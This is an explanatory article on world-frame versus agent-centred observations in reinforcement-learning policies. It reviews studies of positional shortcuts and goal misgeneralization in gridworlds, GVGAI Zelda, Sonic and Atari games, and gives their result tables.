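# World-frame and agent-centred observations, and positional shortcuts in learned policies

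## Coordinate frames and what a policy can learn from them

A control policy is a function that turns observations into actions. An observation may be a list of object positions, a camera image or a robot's joint angles. An action may be a step north, a turn of a steering wheel or a new pose for a gripper. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm runs the policy in an environment, scores the results with a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In imitation learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy to match human demonstrations. Both methods cover only some situations, and cover some of those more often than others. The training distribution describes which situations occur in training and how often. A situation unlike any of them is out-of-distribution.

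Most observations contain positions, which designers can measure from a fixed point in the environment, such as the corner of a room or the top left pixel of a screen, or from the agent itself. This choice determines which situations produce the same input, and therefore what the policy can transfer from one place to another. It also affects which wrong rules can work as well as the right one during training.

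### Three frames

Write pₐ for the position of the agent, pᵢ for the position of some other object i, and φ for the agent's heading, the angle of the direction it faces. Three ways of describing object i are common:

- In the world frame, also called absolute or allocentric, the policy receives pᵢ itself, with pₐ beside it.
- In the relative frame it receives the displacement pᵢ − pₐ. The axes still point east and north, but the origin travels with the agent.
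- In the egocentric frame it receives R(−φ)(pᵢ − pₐ), where R(−φ) is the matrix that rotates a vector back through the heading angle. The axes now mean "ahead" and "to the left".

If an agent faces north and its target is three metres to the north, the displacement is (0, 3), which the rotation turns into (3, 0), or three metres ahead. If the agent faces east and the target is three metres to the east, the displacement is (3, 0) and the egocentric description is again (3, 0), so the two scenes differ in the relative frame but are identical in the egocentric frame.

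*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the egocentric formula. Any object, not just the agent, can serve as the origin, called the anchor, and velocities as well as positions are measured relative to it. The anchor has to matter to the decision. If it is a landmark that never moves, the relative positions differ from the absolute ones only by a constant, so the agent still receives a different input at every place it goes.

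The egocentric observation is invariant to shifts and rotations, meaning it stays the same when the whole scene, including the agent, is moved or turned. Rotating the scene by Q and then shifting it by b takes every position p to Qp + b. The displacement pᵢ − pₐ becomes (Qpᵢ + b) − (Qpₐ + b) = Q(pᵢ − pₐ), because the shift cancels. The agent's heading has also turned, so the matrix that undoes it is now R(−φ)Q⁻¹. Multiplying the new displacement by this matrix gives R(−φ)Q⁻¹Q(pᵢ − pₐ) = R(−φ)(pᵢ − pₐ), which is the original observation. The relative frame is invariant only to shifts, since subtraction removes the shift but leaves the rotation.

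The names vary across the literature. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2022) compares absolute, relative and egocentric observations for simulated pedestrians, with much the same formulas for goals and neighbours. But its relative and egocentric agents also receive their own absolute position, to keep some information about the larger surroundings, so their inputs still reveal location despite the agent-centred names.

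Agent-relative description is an old idea in artificial intelligence, where it is called deictic representation. Agre and Chapman (1987) introduced it to the field in *Pengi*, which describes a program of the same name that played a video game by deciding afresh at each moment what to do. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, contrasted it with descriptions that identify things independently of the agent's location, heading or projects. A deictic description identifies a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing, so it covers more than coordinates. For example, "the cup that I am holding" is deictic, whichever cup that is. Researchers hoped that learning would transfer better with such descriptions. Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2013), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, tested this on a task of uncovering and picking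 up a green block, and found that their deictic agents learned worse than agents with a full list of named blocks. The deictic agents had to steer their own focus of attention and could easily lose their place, a difficulty that simply subtracting coordinates does not create.

### Actions have a frame too

Suppose the egocentric input puts the target three metres ahead. If the actions are "step forward" and "turn left", the right response is the same whichever way the agent faces. If they are "step north" and "step east", the right response depends on the agent's heading, which the rotation has removed from the input. Derstroff and colleagues deal with this by rotating the policy's output back through φ into the world frame. The combined system is then equivariant, which means that rotating the scene rotates the agent's movement by the same angle. Compass moves work without this correction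 in the relative frame, because its axes still point east and north.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave pedestrians in their crowds either Cartesian control, which sets the x and y components of motion, or polar control, which changes a pedestrian's orientation and its speed in that direction. Egocentric observations with polar control tended to give more energy-efficient movement than absolute observations with Cartesian control. Because this comparison changes the observation and the action together, it is stronger evidence for matching the two than for either one alone.

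The same choice arises for robot arms in three dimensions, where a pose combines a position and an orientation. *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training vision-language-action models (robot policies that start from a pretrained vision-language model and output movements), supports both absolute and relative actions. An absolute action is a target pose for the hand in the world frame. A relative action is A⁻¹B, where A is the hand's actual pose at the moment of prediction and B is the target pose. This is the egocentric formula with subtraction and rotation combined in one operation.

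Robot policies often predict a chunk of several future actions at once. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) distinguishes relative actions, which are all measured from the hand's pose at prediction time, from delta actions, which depend on the poses the hand reaches along the way. Absolute actions also carry the robot's own position, so a policy that outputs them has to know where the robot is, whatever frame its observations use.

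In *From Foundation to Application* (2026), switching from absolute to relative joint actions raised the average success rate from 33.7 to 55.0 percent. The paper attributes this to relative targets clustering around a centre and varying less, which turns the task into predicting a local motion. Part of the gain may therefore come from an easier regression problem and not from a rule that transfers better. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) bears more directly on transfer. It compares hand trajectories in the world frame, the robot's frame and a frame that moves with the hand, and finds that world-frame trajectories are highly sensitive to changes in starting state, goal location and layout.

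### Reuse on an empty grid

In an empty 10 by 10 grid with one agent and one target in different cells, the agent can be in any of 100 cells and the target in any of the remaining 99. A policy stored as a lookup table therefore needs 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries in the world frame. In the relative frame, the policy observes only the target's displacement from the agent. Each of the displacement's two components is an integer from −9 to 9, and they cannot both be zero, so the table needs 19 × 19 − 1 = 360 entries.

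Each displacement corresponds to 27.5 arrangements on average. Reuse is greatest for nearby targets, since "one cell to the right" occurs in 90 arrangements and "nine right and nine up" in only one. The amount of reuse also depends on the task. On an empty grid, the displacement alone determines the correct move, but interior walls would make the agent's position matter too.

Unlike a lookup table, a neural network can generalize across entries, but it needs some reason to do so. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, considers a simple network whose input is a 7 by 7 grid, with walls around the edge, flattened into a list of 49 numbers. An agent beside the left wall in row 2 appears at entry 15, and one beside the same wall in row 4 appears at entry 29. Training the first agent not to walk into the wall changes the weights for entry 15 but has almost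 no effect on those for entry 29. Charniak then redraws the grid with the agent always at the centre. The agent is now at entry 60 and the wall at entry 59 in both cases, so what the network learns in one row also applies in the other. The redrawn grid has to be larger, 11 by 11, to keep the whole room in view from any corner.

### One target, three rules

Now let the target stand in the top right corner of the 10 by 10 grid in every training episode, while the agent starts in any other cell. A move into the edge leaves the agent where it is. The reward is 1 for arrival, minus a small charge for each step. Consider three rules:

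- Go to the target: make any move that shortens the distance to it.
- Go to the corner: move right until the right-hand edge, then up.
- Move only up or right: move right unless the target is in the agent's own column, and in that case move up.

All three rules take a shortest path from each of the 99 starting cells and earn full reward. If the target is moved to column 3, row 3 and the agent starts at column 6, row 6, the rules send it in different directions. The first leads down and to the left. The second leads to the empty corner. The third sends the agent right until it reaches the wall, where it keeps trying to move right.

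A positional shortcut is a rule that uses place or direction instead of the feature that earns the reward, so it works only while the two coincide. It can be a location proxy, which sends the agent to a particular place ("go to the corner"), or a direction proxy, which keeps it moving a particular way ("move only up or right"). A well-known example of a direction proxy is an agent in the video game CoinRun that runs to the right and ignores the coin.

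Which of these rules a policy can follow depends on its input. The table assumes a policy without memory.

| Input | Go to the target | Go to the corner | Only up or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions of agent and target | yes | yes | yes |
| Displacement to the target only | yes | no | yes |
| Displacement, plus visible walls or the agent's own coordinates | yes | yes | yes |
| Displacement only, with quarter-turn symmetry in the network | yes | no | no |

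Two cases prove the "no" for the corner in the second row. In the first, the agent is halfway up the right-hand edge, where only a move up brings it nearer the corner. In the second, it is halfway along the top edge, where only a move right does. The target is two cells to the agent's left in both cases, so the displacement is (−2, 0) each time. A policy that receives only the displacement must therefore make the same move in both cases, and that move is wrong in at least one of them.

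The location proxy becomes available again whenever the input reveals where the agent is. The agent's own coordinates reveal this directly. Visible walls, as in Charniak's centred grid, reveal it indirectly, because the corner is one more object at some displacement from the agent and "go to where the walls meet" is then an agent-relative rule. The method of Derstroff and colleagues discards the anchor's absolute position but relies on static objects in the scene as landmarks, since some tasks need them. Images also leak position. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that convolutional networks recover absolute position from the image border and the zeros padded around it, even though they apply the same filter at every point of the image.

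The direction proxy is harder to remove. It does not use the agent's location, so hiding the location has no effect on it. If the reward had no time penalty, a policy could even ignore its observations, choose "up" or "right" with equal probability at every step, and still eventually reach the target.

Rotational symmetry excludes the direction proxy. In a network built with this symmetry, a quarter turn of the displacement always turns the chosen move by a quarter turn. Training with the target in the top right corner teaches "target three to the right, move right". Rotating that rule by two quarter turns gives "target three to the left, move left". The 99 displacements that occur in training and their rotated copies cover all 360 possible displacements, so training with the target in a single corner determines the rule for all of them. Mirror symmetry about both axes has the same effect.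 In Charniak's experiments, with one training layout and a new goal location at test, agents finished 18 percent of test games in the world frame and 35 percent with the centred grid. When the network also had rotation and mirror symmetry, they finished 89 percent.

An egocentric frame with forward and turning moves also helps, provided that the agent's heading varies. If the agent always starts facing east, it can earn full reward in the corner task with the rule "go forward and only turn left", which is still a direction proxy, but defined relative to the agent's body. Varying the target's position during training works without any change to the input, because the shortcut loses reward when the target lies to the left or below.

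### Why reward does not settle the matter

When the target is always in the top right corner, a lookup-table policy on displacements uses only 99 of its 360 entries in training. Reward depends on what the policy does in the states it visits, so the other 261 entries can each hold any of the four moves without affecting training reward. That leaves 4²⁶¹ policies, roughly 10¹⁵⁷, that behave identically in training, so they can't be ranked by reward.

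*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states this in general form. It calls a training layout non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such layouts never give a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally, and adding a few layouts that do may not be enough. Suppose rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the goals diverge in a fraction α of training layouts. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere then loses at most α in expected reward. If training stops within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy can pass as good enough. On the grid, if the target leaves the corner in one episode out of a hundred, the corner rule loses at most 0.01. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not give its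 probability.

How likely a policy is to learn a positional shortcut depends on which rules are easy for it to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data similar to the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from them. In their toy example, they trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, the number of white pixels and location all solve this task. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such preferences to inductive bias, the combined assumptions in the architecture, training data, loss function and optimization method. They remark that a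 convolutional network could not, by design, take this shortcut. Given what *Position, Padding and Predictions* found about borders, that claim is safer for the toy example than for convolutional networks in general.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why networks can favour easy cues. It studies linear networks by splitting what the network has to learn into independent components. The error in each component shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λ is larger for features that dominate the data. The network therefore first learns the features that most training examples share. These features also keep more influence on the output after training, as long as examples within each group vary enough. On real image sets, shortcut features predicted the label less well than the intended ones but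 aligned better with the components learned fastest.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also derives an early advantage for shortcuts. It finds that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours the correct feature. These results are about classifiers, so applying them to policies takes an extra step. It is not clear that random batches would help in the corner task, where the two cues never conflict in training.

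In the corner task, the corner is an easier cue than the target. Going to the corner requires only the agent's own position, while going to the target requires comparing that position with the target's. A target that never moves also gives the network a constant input, which acts as a bias term, and nothing in training ties the action to it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect agents to learn proxies for similar reasons, either because the proxies' features are simpler or because they give more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

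*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that a policy can produce such a coincidence by its own behaviour, even if the designer did not arrange one. The agent starts in a corridor, receives a green or purple signal once, and must reach the goal of that colour at the far end. It can remember the signal, and it observes its own location. Once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, it can tell from its location which signal it received, so it can ignore the signal itself without losing reward. When Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, agents slipped from one path to the other and could no longer choose the correct goal. An agent could have been on either path with either signal in the original maze, but the agents had stopped visiting each path with the other path's signal. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls the problem out-of-trajectory generalization,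 since the environment is the same and only the route through it is new.

### Two ways to fail

A policy can fail in a new situation because it no longer acts competently, which is a capability failure. It can also competently pursue something other than what it was rewarded for, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can reach much worse states than an incompetent one.

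Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difference between goal misgeneralization and capability failure with a maze whose start and goal stay fixed throughout training. If the goal is then moved, a policy that reliably travels to the old goal square has misgeneralized. A policy that memorized one sequence of moves gets stuck if the start is moved, which is a capability failure. To distinguish the two by calculation, they compare the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some square in the maze with the probability that it came from a mechanical policy with no goal. The probability of the "agent" explanation was 0.9999 for the path to the old goal and 0.07 for the stuck policy. The method needs a list of candidate goals with a prior probability for each, and the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers mostly judge from behaviour.

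Positional shortcuts can cause either kind of failure. Charniak reports that a world-frame agent trained with a single goal position still heads for that position after the goal has moved, because it uses location as a proxy for the goal. But nearly all of his agents that picked the highest-valued move at every step also fell into loops at test time, with "up" as the best move in one cell and "down" as the best move in the cell above it. While looping, they weren't heading for any particular location.

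## Small grid games: training with the goal on the left, testing on the right

Hiding an agent's location stops it from learning "go to the corner", but not from learning "keep going left". In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ran an early direct test of this difference. They trained agents on small arcade games seen from above, varying only the picture the agents received, and tested them on new levels. They expected agents to generalize poorly from a fixed overhead view and better from a view that follows the agent, as in first-person games such as Doom.

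### Three changes to the picture

The games come from GVGAI, a framework for simple arcade games. In its version of Zelda, the agent has to get a key and reach a door while avoiding moving enemies, which it can kill with a sword. Simple Zelda has only the key and the door, in a room without interior walls. Ye and colleagues used three transformations of the picture:

- Translation shifts the picture so that the agent is always at the centre, with black padding around the map.
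- Rotation turns the picture so that the agent always faces up.
- Cropping keeps only a window around the agent, for example 5 by 5 cells.

Translating the image gives the relative frame, and translating and rotating it gives the egocentric frame. Derstroff and colleagues do the equivalent with lists of object coordinates. A cropped view is already centred on the agent, so translation doesn't change it, and the three transformations allow six combinations instead of eight.

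When the picture rotates, the program has to rotate the policy's actions back. If the agent faces right and the policy chooses "up", the game receives "right". The policy can then reach an object on any side with the same routine, turning until the object is ahead and then moving up.

Ye and colleagues trained the agents with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which trains a policy alongside an estimate of future reward and reinforces actions that turn out better than the estimate. The network had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and took the last four frames as input, at 84 by 84 pixels. They trained three models for each of the six combinations, for 200 to 400 million frames, and ran each model 20 times on every level. In every combination, the agent started each game facing a random direction and was drawn as a plain coloured square instead of its usual image.

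### The key moves to the other side

In Simple Zelda the agent starts in the centre of the room. The key and the door are both to its left in every training level and both to its right in every test level. Each set has 1,190 levels, one for every way to put a key and a door in two of the 35 cells on its side (35 × 34).

The table gives the percentage of games won, with the standard deviation across the three models. Zelda here is the full game, with 5 training levels and 45 test levels, all designed by people.

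| View | Simple Zelda, test | Simple Zelda, training | Zelda, test | Zelda, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 0.4 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 17.6 |
| Rotate | 70.5 ± 10.4 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 1.1 ± 1.3 | 81.0 ± 14.8 |
| Translate | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 1.0 ± 1.5 | 78.7 ± 18.6 |
| Translate, rotate | 49.0 ± 1.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 0.9 ± 1.4 | 75.0 ± 19.2 |
| Crop, translate | 14.9 ± 3.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 5.2 ± 2.8 | 66.7 ± 21.8 |
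| Crop, translate, rotate | 62.9 ± 3.6 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 22.0 ± 4.5 | 65.7 ± 19.7 |

With the plain view, agents won every training game in Simple Zelda and essentially no test games. Ye and colleagues looked at recordings from preliminary experiments and found that the agents had learned to go left. Because the door is to the right of the key in some training levels, the agents must also have learned to find their way around the left half of the room. But they went to that half whether or not the key was there.

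Centring the picture barely helps because "go left" doesn't depend on where the agent is. In the centred view, the key starts to the left of centre in every training game and to the right in every test game, so the two sets share no starting pictures. The network's final layer also has separate weights for the left and right sides of the picture. What it learns about keys on the left therefore helps little with keys on the right, much as Charniak's flattened grid prevented what was learned about one row from carrying over to another.

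Rotating the view with the agent breaks the link between the key and one side of the picture. If the key is to the west, it appears ahead when the agent faces west, on the left when it faces north, behind when it faces east and on the right when it faces south. Turning the whole level, including the agent, also leaves the egocentric view unchanged. So if the room looks the same after a half turn, the centred and rotated test levels should look exactly like the training levels.

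By that argument, the agents with both translation and rotation should have won nearly all their test games, but they won 49.0 percent, or 62.9 percent with cropping added. The training and test pictures must still have differed in some way that affected the policies. Ye and colleagues don't explain the gap. The images of the key and the door also turn with the picture, so they could reveal which way is west. But replacing every object with a square gave results similar to replacing only the agent with one, which counts against that explanation.

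Rotation alone had the highest average, at 70.5 percent. This is less surprising given that the agent starts in the centre of the room. With three models and a standard deviation of 10.4 points, the result doesn't show that rotation alone is better than all three transformations together.

### Did the random headings do the work?

All six combinations used random starting headings, so the agents started in the same game situations whatever their view. In an unrotated view the agent is a plain square that doesn't show its heading, so all four headings give the same starting picture, while in a rotated view they give four different pictures, with the key on a different side in each. Rotating the view therefore changed the frame and also made the training data more varied.

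For this reason, the rise from 0.0 to 70.5 percent doesn't show what rotation would do for an agent whose heading never varied. An agent that always started facing west would see the key ahead at the start of every training game and could learn to go forward. Ye and colleagues say random headings were necessary in practice and believe these headings stopped agents from memorizing an opening sequence, but they give no results without them. Two useful controls would have been a rotated view with a fixed starting heading, and random quarter turns of the picture and the actions, unrelated to the agent's heading. In the conference version of their paper, they call data augmentation, meaning extra variety in the training inputs, a side effect of the transformations.

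Training on more varied states can remove a shortcut without changing the frame. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, illustrate this with a cross-shaped grid whose goal is at the centre. Each of four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. Along the shortest paths, the colour alone determines the correct move, so a policy can learn to rely on colour and then fail when the background is white. If the agent also visits the other arms in each level, colour no longer predicts the move. Their method, Explore-Go, starts every training episode with a period of exploration to produce such visits, and it improved test performance on several benchmarks. In Simple Zelda, this exploration would sometimes leave the agent at the left-hand wall with the key to its right, where "go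 left" fails.

### Orientation leaking through the agent's image

In preliminary experiments, Ye and colleagues found that agents still went left at test time, even with cropping, translation and rotation combined. This view hid the agent's location and always turned its heading to up, so consistently going left should have been impossible. But the rotation also turned the small image of the agent, which then looked different for each heading. They concluded that the policy was reading its compass direction from those pixels, and replaced the image with a square.

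The image thus restored the information about heading that rotation had removed. A policy that knows its heading can work out which of its moves will take it west, so it can use "go left" again. A square looks the same after any quarter turn, so it reveals nothing about heading. Using a square improved test performance in every experiment that Ye and colleagues ran.

They compare this to a shortcut that Song, Jiang and colleagues found in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog (*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding horizontal progress, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, showed that the agents relied heavily on the scoreboard and its timer. In a deterministic game, an agent that repeats the same run reaches the same place at the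 same time, so the timer tracks its progress through the level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach a training reward of 5,000, the same as agents that saw the whole screen.

Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test reward by about a tenth, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a larger one. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The scoreboard was probably not the only problem, because the saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backward as Sonic moves forward.

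Suau and colleagues group timers with agents' postures and past action sequences. All three can indicate the agent's situation while its policy keeps following the same routes. The image in Zelda is a different case, because it shows the agent's heading on any route. The shortcut worked in Zelda because the level designers had put every key on the same side.

Song and colleagues also analyse the problem in a linear control task. The policy receives two encodings of the state. The first is the same in every level, while the second is ten times as long and differs between levels. With a single training level, the policy can combine a solution based on the first encoding, with weight α, and one based on the second, with weight 1 − α. Any α gives perfect control in that level, but only α = 1 works in other levels. They prove that in a one-step version of the task, gradient descent can't remove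 the part of the policy that depends on the second encoding. In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the second encoding's length, and shrank when they added more linear layers to the policy.

### Cropping and its costs

The full Zelda game gave a different ranking. Without cropping, agents won no more than 1.1 percent of test games under any combination. Agents trained with cropping and translation won 5.2 percent, and adding rotation raised this to 22.0 percent. With only five training levels, a network given the whole map can memorize the layouts. A small window is more likely to look the same in different levels, because many levels have, for example, a wall on the left and open floor ahead.

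The first version of the paper covered only the two Zelda games. The conference version reports the same numbers for them and adds two more games, each with 5 human-designed training levels and 50 algorithm-generated test levels. In Boulderdash the agent collects ten diamonds and then heads for an exit while avoiding enemies and falling boulders. In Discrete Solarfox it steers a spaceship that never stops, collecting diamonds while avoiding bullets and the edges of the map.

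| View | Boulderdash, test | Boulderdash, training | Solarfox, test | Solarfox, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 19.0 ± 29.1 | 49.0 ± 7.1 | 87.7 ± 15.1 |
| Rotate | 0.1 ± 0.4 | 12.3 ± 11.6 | 1.5 ± 1.5 | 29.5 ± 17.8 |
| Translate | 0.2 ± 0.5 | 30.0 ± 12.6 | 86.1 ± 3.0 | 87.0 ± 14.5 |
| Translate, rotate | 0.0 ± 0.3 | 28.3 ± 11.7 | 55.1 ± 12.2 | 74.0 ± 16.9 |
| Crop, translate | 0.8 ± 1.3 | 8.3 ± 12.3 | 90.7 ± 6.8 | 95.7 ± 9.0 |
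| Crop, translate, rotate | 1.0 ± 1.3 | 10.7 ± 12.4 | 86.4 ± 3.8 | 85.5 ± 14.8 |

In Solarfox, translation accounted for most of the improvement, and rotation mostly did harm. Rotation alone cut test wins from 49.0 to 1.5 percent. Ye and colleagues suggest that translation matters here because the game depends on distances between the ship and everything around it. The conference version concludes that agents trained on five levels can beat up to 90 percent of new ones. That figure comes from Solarfox without rotation, where the plain view already won about half the games, so it is weak evidence about the left-right problem.

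Every version failed at Boulderdash. The agents couldn't see how many diamonds they had collected, and in some levels it is impossible to collect them all. They also did somewhat worse in training with cropping, although the results vary too much between models to be sure. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that cropping discards global information. Their example is an enemy outside the window that the agent should kill before it grows stronger.

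Earle, Jiang and Togelius (2024), from the same laboratory, measured this trade-off in *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators*. Their agents design game levels, changing one tile at a time to make a maze with a long route through it. Every agent's view was centred on its current tile, and only the window size varied. They trained the agents on 16 by 16 maps, where a 31 by 31 window always shows the whole map, then tested them on maps of that size and larger.

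On 16 by 16 mazes, agents with the full view earned an average reward of 51.4, against 22.5 for agents with an 8 by 8 window. On 32 by 32 mazes, the full-view agents earned −14.7 and the small-window agents 59.1. Earle and colleagues think the full-view agents were working out their global position from the border around the map, and lost track of it when the border was in a different place. If so, centring had left a location cue in the observation, and cropping removed most of it. Varying the shape of the map during training removed the full view's advantage on familiar sizes. In mazes of random shape up to 16 by 16, the small-window agents earned 20.1 and the full-view agents 18.7.

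*Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2025) extends the result to three agents editing a map together. The agents also performed and generalized better with small windows of 3 by 3.

### Centring with varied goals

In Charniak's gridworld study, from the same year as the Zelda experiments, centring alone made a large difference, which seems at first to contradict the Zelda results. His board encoding flattens the 7 by 7 grid into a list, with two trainable numbers for each cell that depend on whether it holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A single matrix of weights turns the list into scores for the four moves. The agent-centred encoding works the same way but uses an 11 by 11 grid, so it needs about two and a half times as many weights. It never rotates the scene, so it corresponds to translation in the Zelda experiments.

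Charniak trained agents on between 1 and 16 games, each with its own start and goal, and tested them on 10 games whose goals had not been goals in training. Agents had 100 moves to finish each game. He repeated this 20 times with new games. The agents learned with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes moves more likely when they lead to high reward. (Deep Q-learning agents that always picked the highest-valued move finished only 5 to 9 percent of test games with the board encoding.) The table gives the percentage of test games finished.

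| Training games | Board encoding | Agent-centred encoding | Agent-centred, with rotation and mirror symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 35 | 89 |
| 2 | 20 | 62 | 91 |
| 4 | 26 | 88 | 97 |
| 8 | 24 | 93 | 100 |
| 16 | 28 | 90 | 100 |

The percentages in Charniak's text differ slightly from those in his tables for the first two encodings, but the contrast between the two encodings is just as large. The agent-centred policies also took more direct routes. After 16 training games, their successful runs were on average 2.3 moves longer than the shortest path, compared with 14.6 for the board encoding. They gave 3 percent of their probability to moves that the four neighbouring cells show to be wrong, such as walking into a wall, compared with 12 percent for the board encoding.

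Charniak's games differ from Simple Zelda in their training goals. Charniak chose starts and goals at random, so a handful of games was enough to put the goal on several sides of the agent. Centring then let the policy reuse what it had learned about each direction anywhere on the grid. All 1,190 training levels of Simple Zelda had the key on the same side, so the policy learned nothing about the other side that it could reuse. Charniak's results with a single training game are closer to that case, since most of the gain came from symmetry rather than centring. He built the symmetry into the policy by using the same weights for each rotated or mirrored part of the grid, an approach researchers have since applied to robot policies. Adding a training term that encouraged agents to vary their moves raised the success rate with one game to 94 percent, but successful runs became less direct.

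In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) had already found that centring the view on the agent helped in a different kind of test. Their agents followed written instructions in a 9 by 9 room. They learned to pick up ten objects and to carry three of them to a bed, and were then tested on carrying the other seven there. They succeeded in 40 percent of test trials with a fixed view of the room and in 60 percent with a 5 by 5 window centred on the agent, although the smaller view made the training task harder to learn.

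Hill and colleagues also tried a centred window large enough to always show the whole room. Agents with this view succeeded in 64 percent of test trials, about the same as with the small window, so the benefit came from centring rather than from hiding part of the room. The experiment had only five agents in each condition, and the test changed which object to carry, not where the goal was. The results therefore support the broad claim that centring helps generalization, but the experiment did not test for rules like "go left".

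*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) studied people and agents playing a coin-collecting game together. It gave the agents an agent-centred view because such views promote generalization. Human players found the same kind of view confusing in pilot tests, so the study gave them a fixed view of the room instead.

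## Atari, Tag and Foosball: object positions measured from the player or the ball

Agents that play Atari games can also fail when familiar things appear in slightly different places. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) reported an early example from Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky and colleagues trained agents on the ordinary game and then moved the paddle up by a few pixels. With the raised paddle, agents that had learned from the image with A3C, a leading method at the time, averaged 0.60 points per game. Agents that also received maps of the objects averaged 11.10. Both scores varied widely, and Kansky and colleagues didn't record A3C's score on the ordinary game, so the size of the fall is unknown. Their own system scored 41.42 with the raised paddle and 36.33 on the ordinary game. It learns rules that predict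 what will happen to an object from the objects near it, applies each rule everywhere on the screen, and uses the rules to plan. It therefore differs from A3C both in using relative positions and in planning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frame.

Raising the paddle also brings it closer to the bricks. Moving the whole picture avoids this because all the distances between objects stay the same. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) moved the picture in five Atari games by at most two pixels along each axis. In Pong, the score fell to −21, the worst possible result.

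*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of altered Atari games for tests of this kind. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 in this version. Agents trained on the altered version scored 18.1 in it, so it isn't harder to play.

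Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already traced the fault to the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, so an agent can line up its own paddle with the opponent's and ignore the ball. Their agents received features that included horizontal and vertical distances between objects, and the researchers corrected the fault by removing the distances that involved the opponent's paddle. A relative input doesn't rule out this shortcut by itself, because it can include the opponent's displacement from the agent as well as the ball's.

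Giving an agent a list of objects instead of a picture can make the problem worse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025), agents with several kinds of input all scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong. When the opponent stood still, the agent given a list of world-frame positions scored −21, and the one given the ordinary image scored −4.38. An agent given an image with everything except the objects blanked out still scored 20.

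HackAtari later grew to more than 224 variants of over 33 games, including a version of Space Invaders in which the protective shields stand one or three pixels further right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used 15 of the variants to compare agents with more than 120 people, each of whom practised one game and then played its variant. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the image-based methods, lost more than half its score in 10. Most variants change the rules or remove a danger, so these failures don't necessarily come from positional shortcuts.

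### Five agents, two frames

Derstroff and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from the coordinates. They call their anchor-relative input ORCA (Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor). The input lists each object's type, position and velocity, and ORCA subtracts the anchor's position and velocity from those of every object. In Atari, the anchor is the paddle or character that the agent controls. In Asterix, the character collects cauldrons that appear in different rows. If the character is at row 1, column 0 and a cauldron is at row 1, column 5, the cauldron's relative position is five columns to the right. It is the same if the character is at row 3, column 4 and the cauldron is at row 3, column 9. The anchor stays in the list, with zeros for its position and velocity.

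The proof of invariance uses the cancellation shown earlier for positions and notes that a fixed shift doesn't change velocities. If two scenes give identical observations, any policy must give them identical action probabilities, whatever its architecture or training. The proof works with any object in the scene as the anchor. The full version also covers rotations, but Atari characters have no meaningful heading, so ORCA only subtracts in those games. The Atari results therefore all concern shifts, and these agents can still use "keep going left", as they could in the centred view of Simple Zelda.

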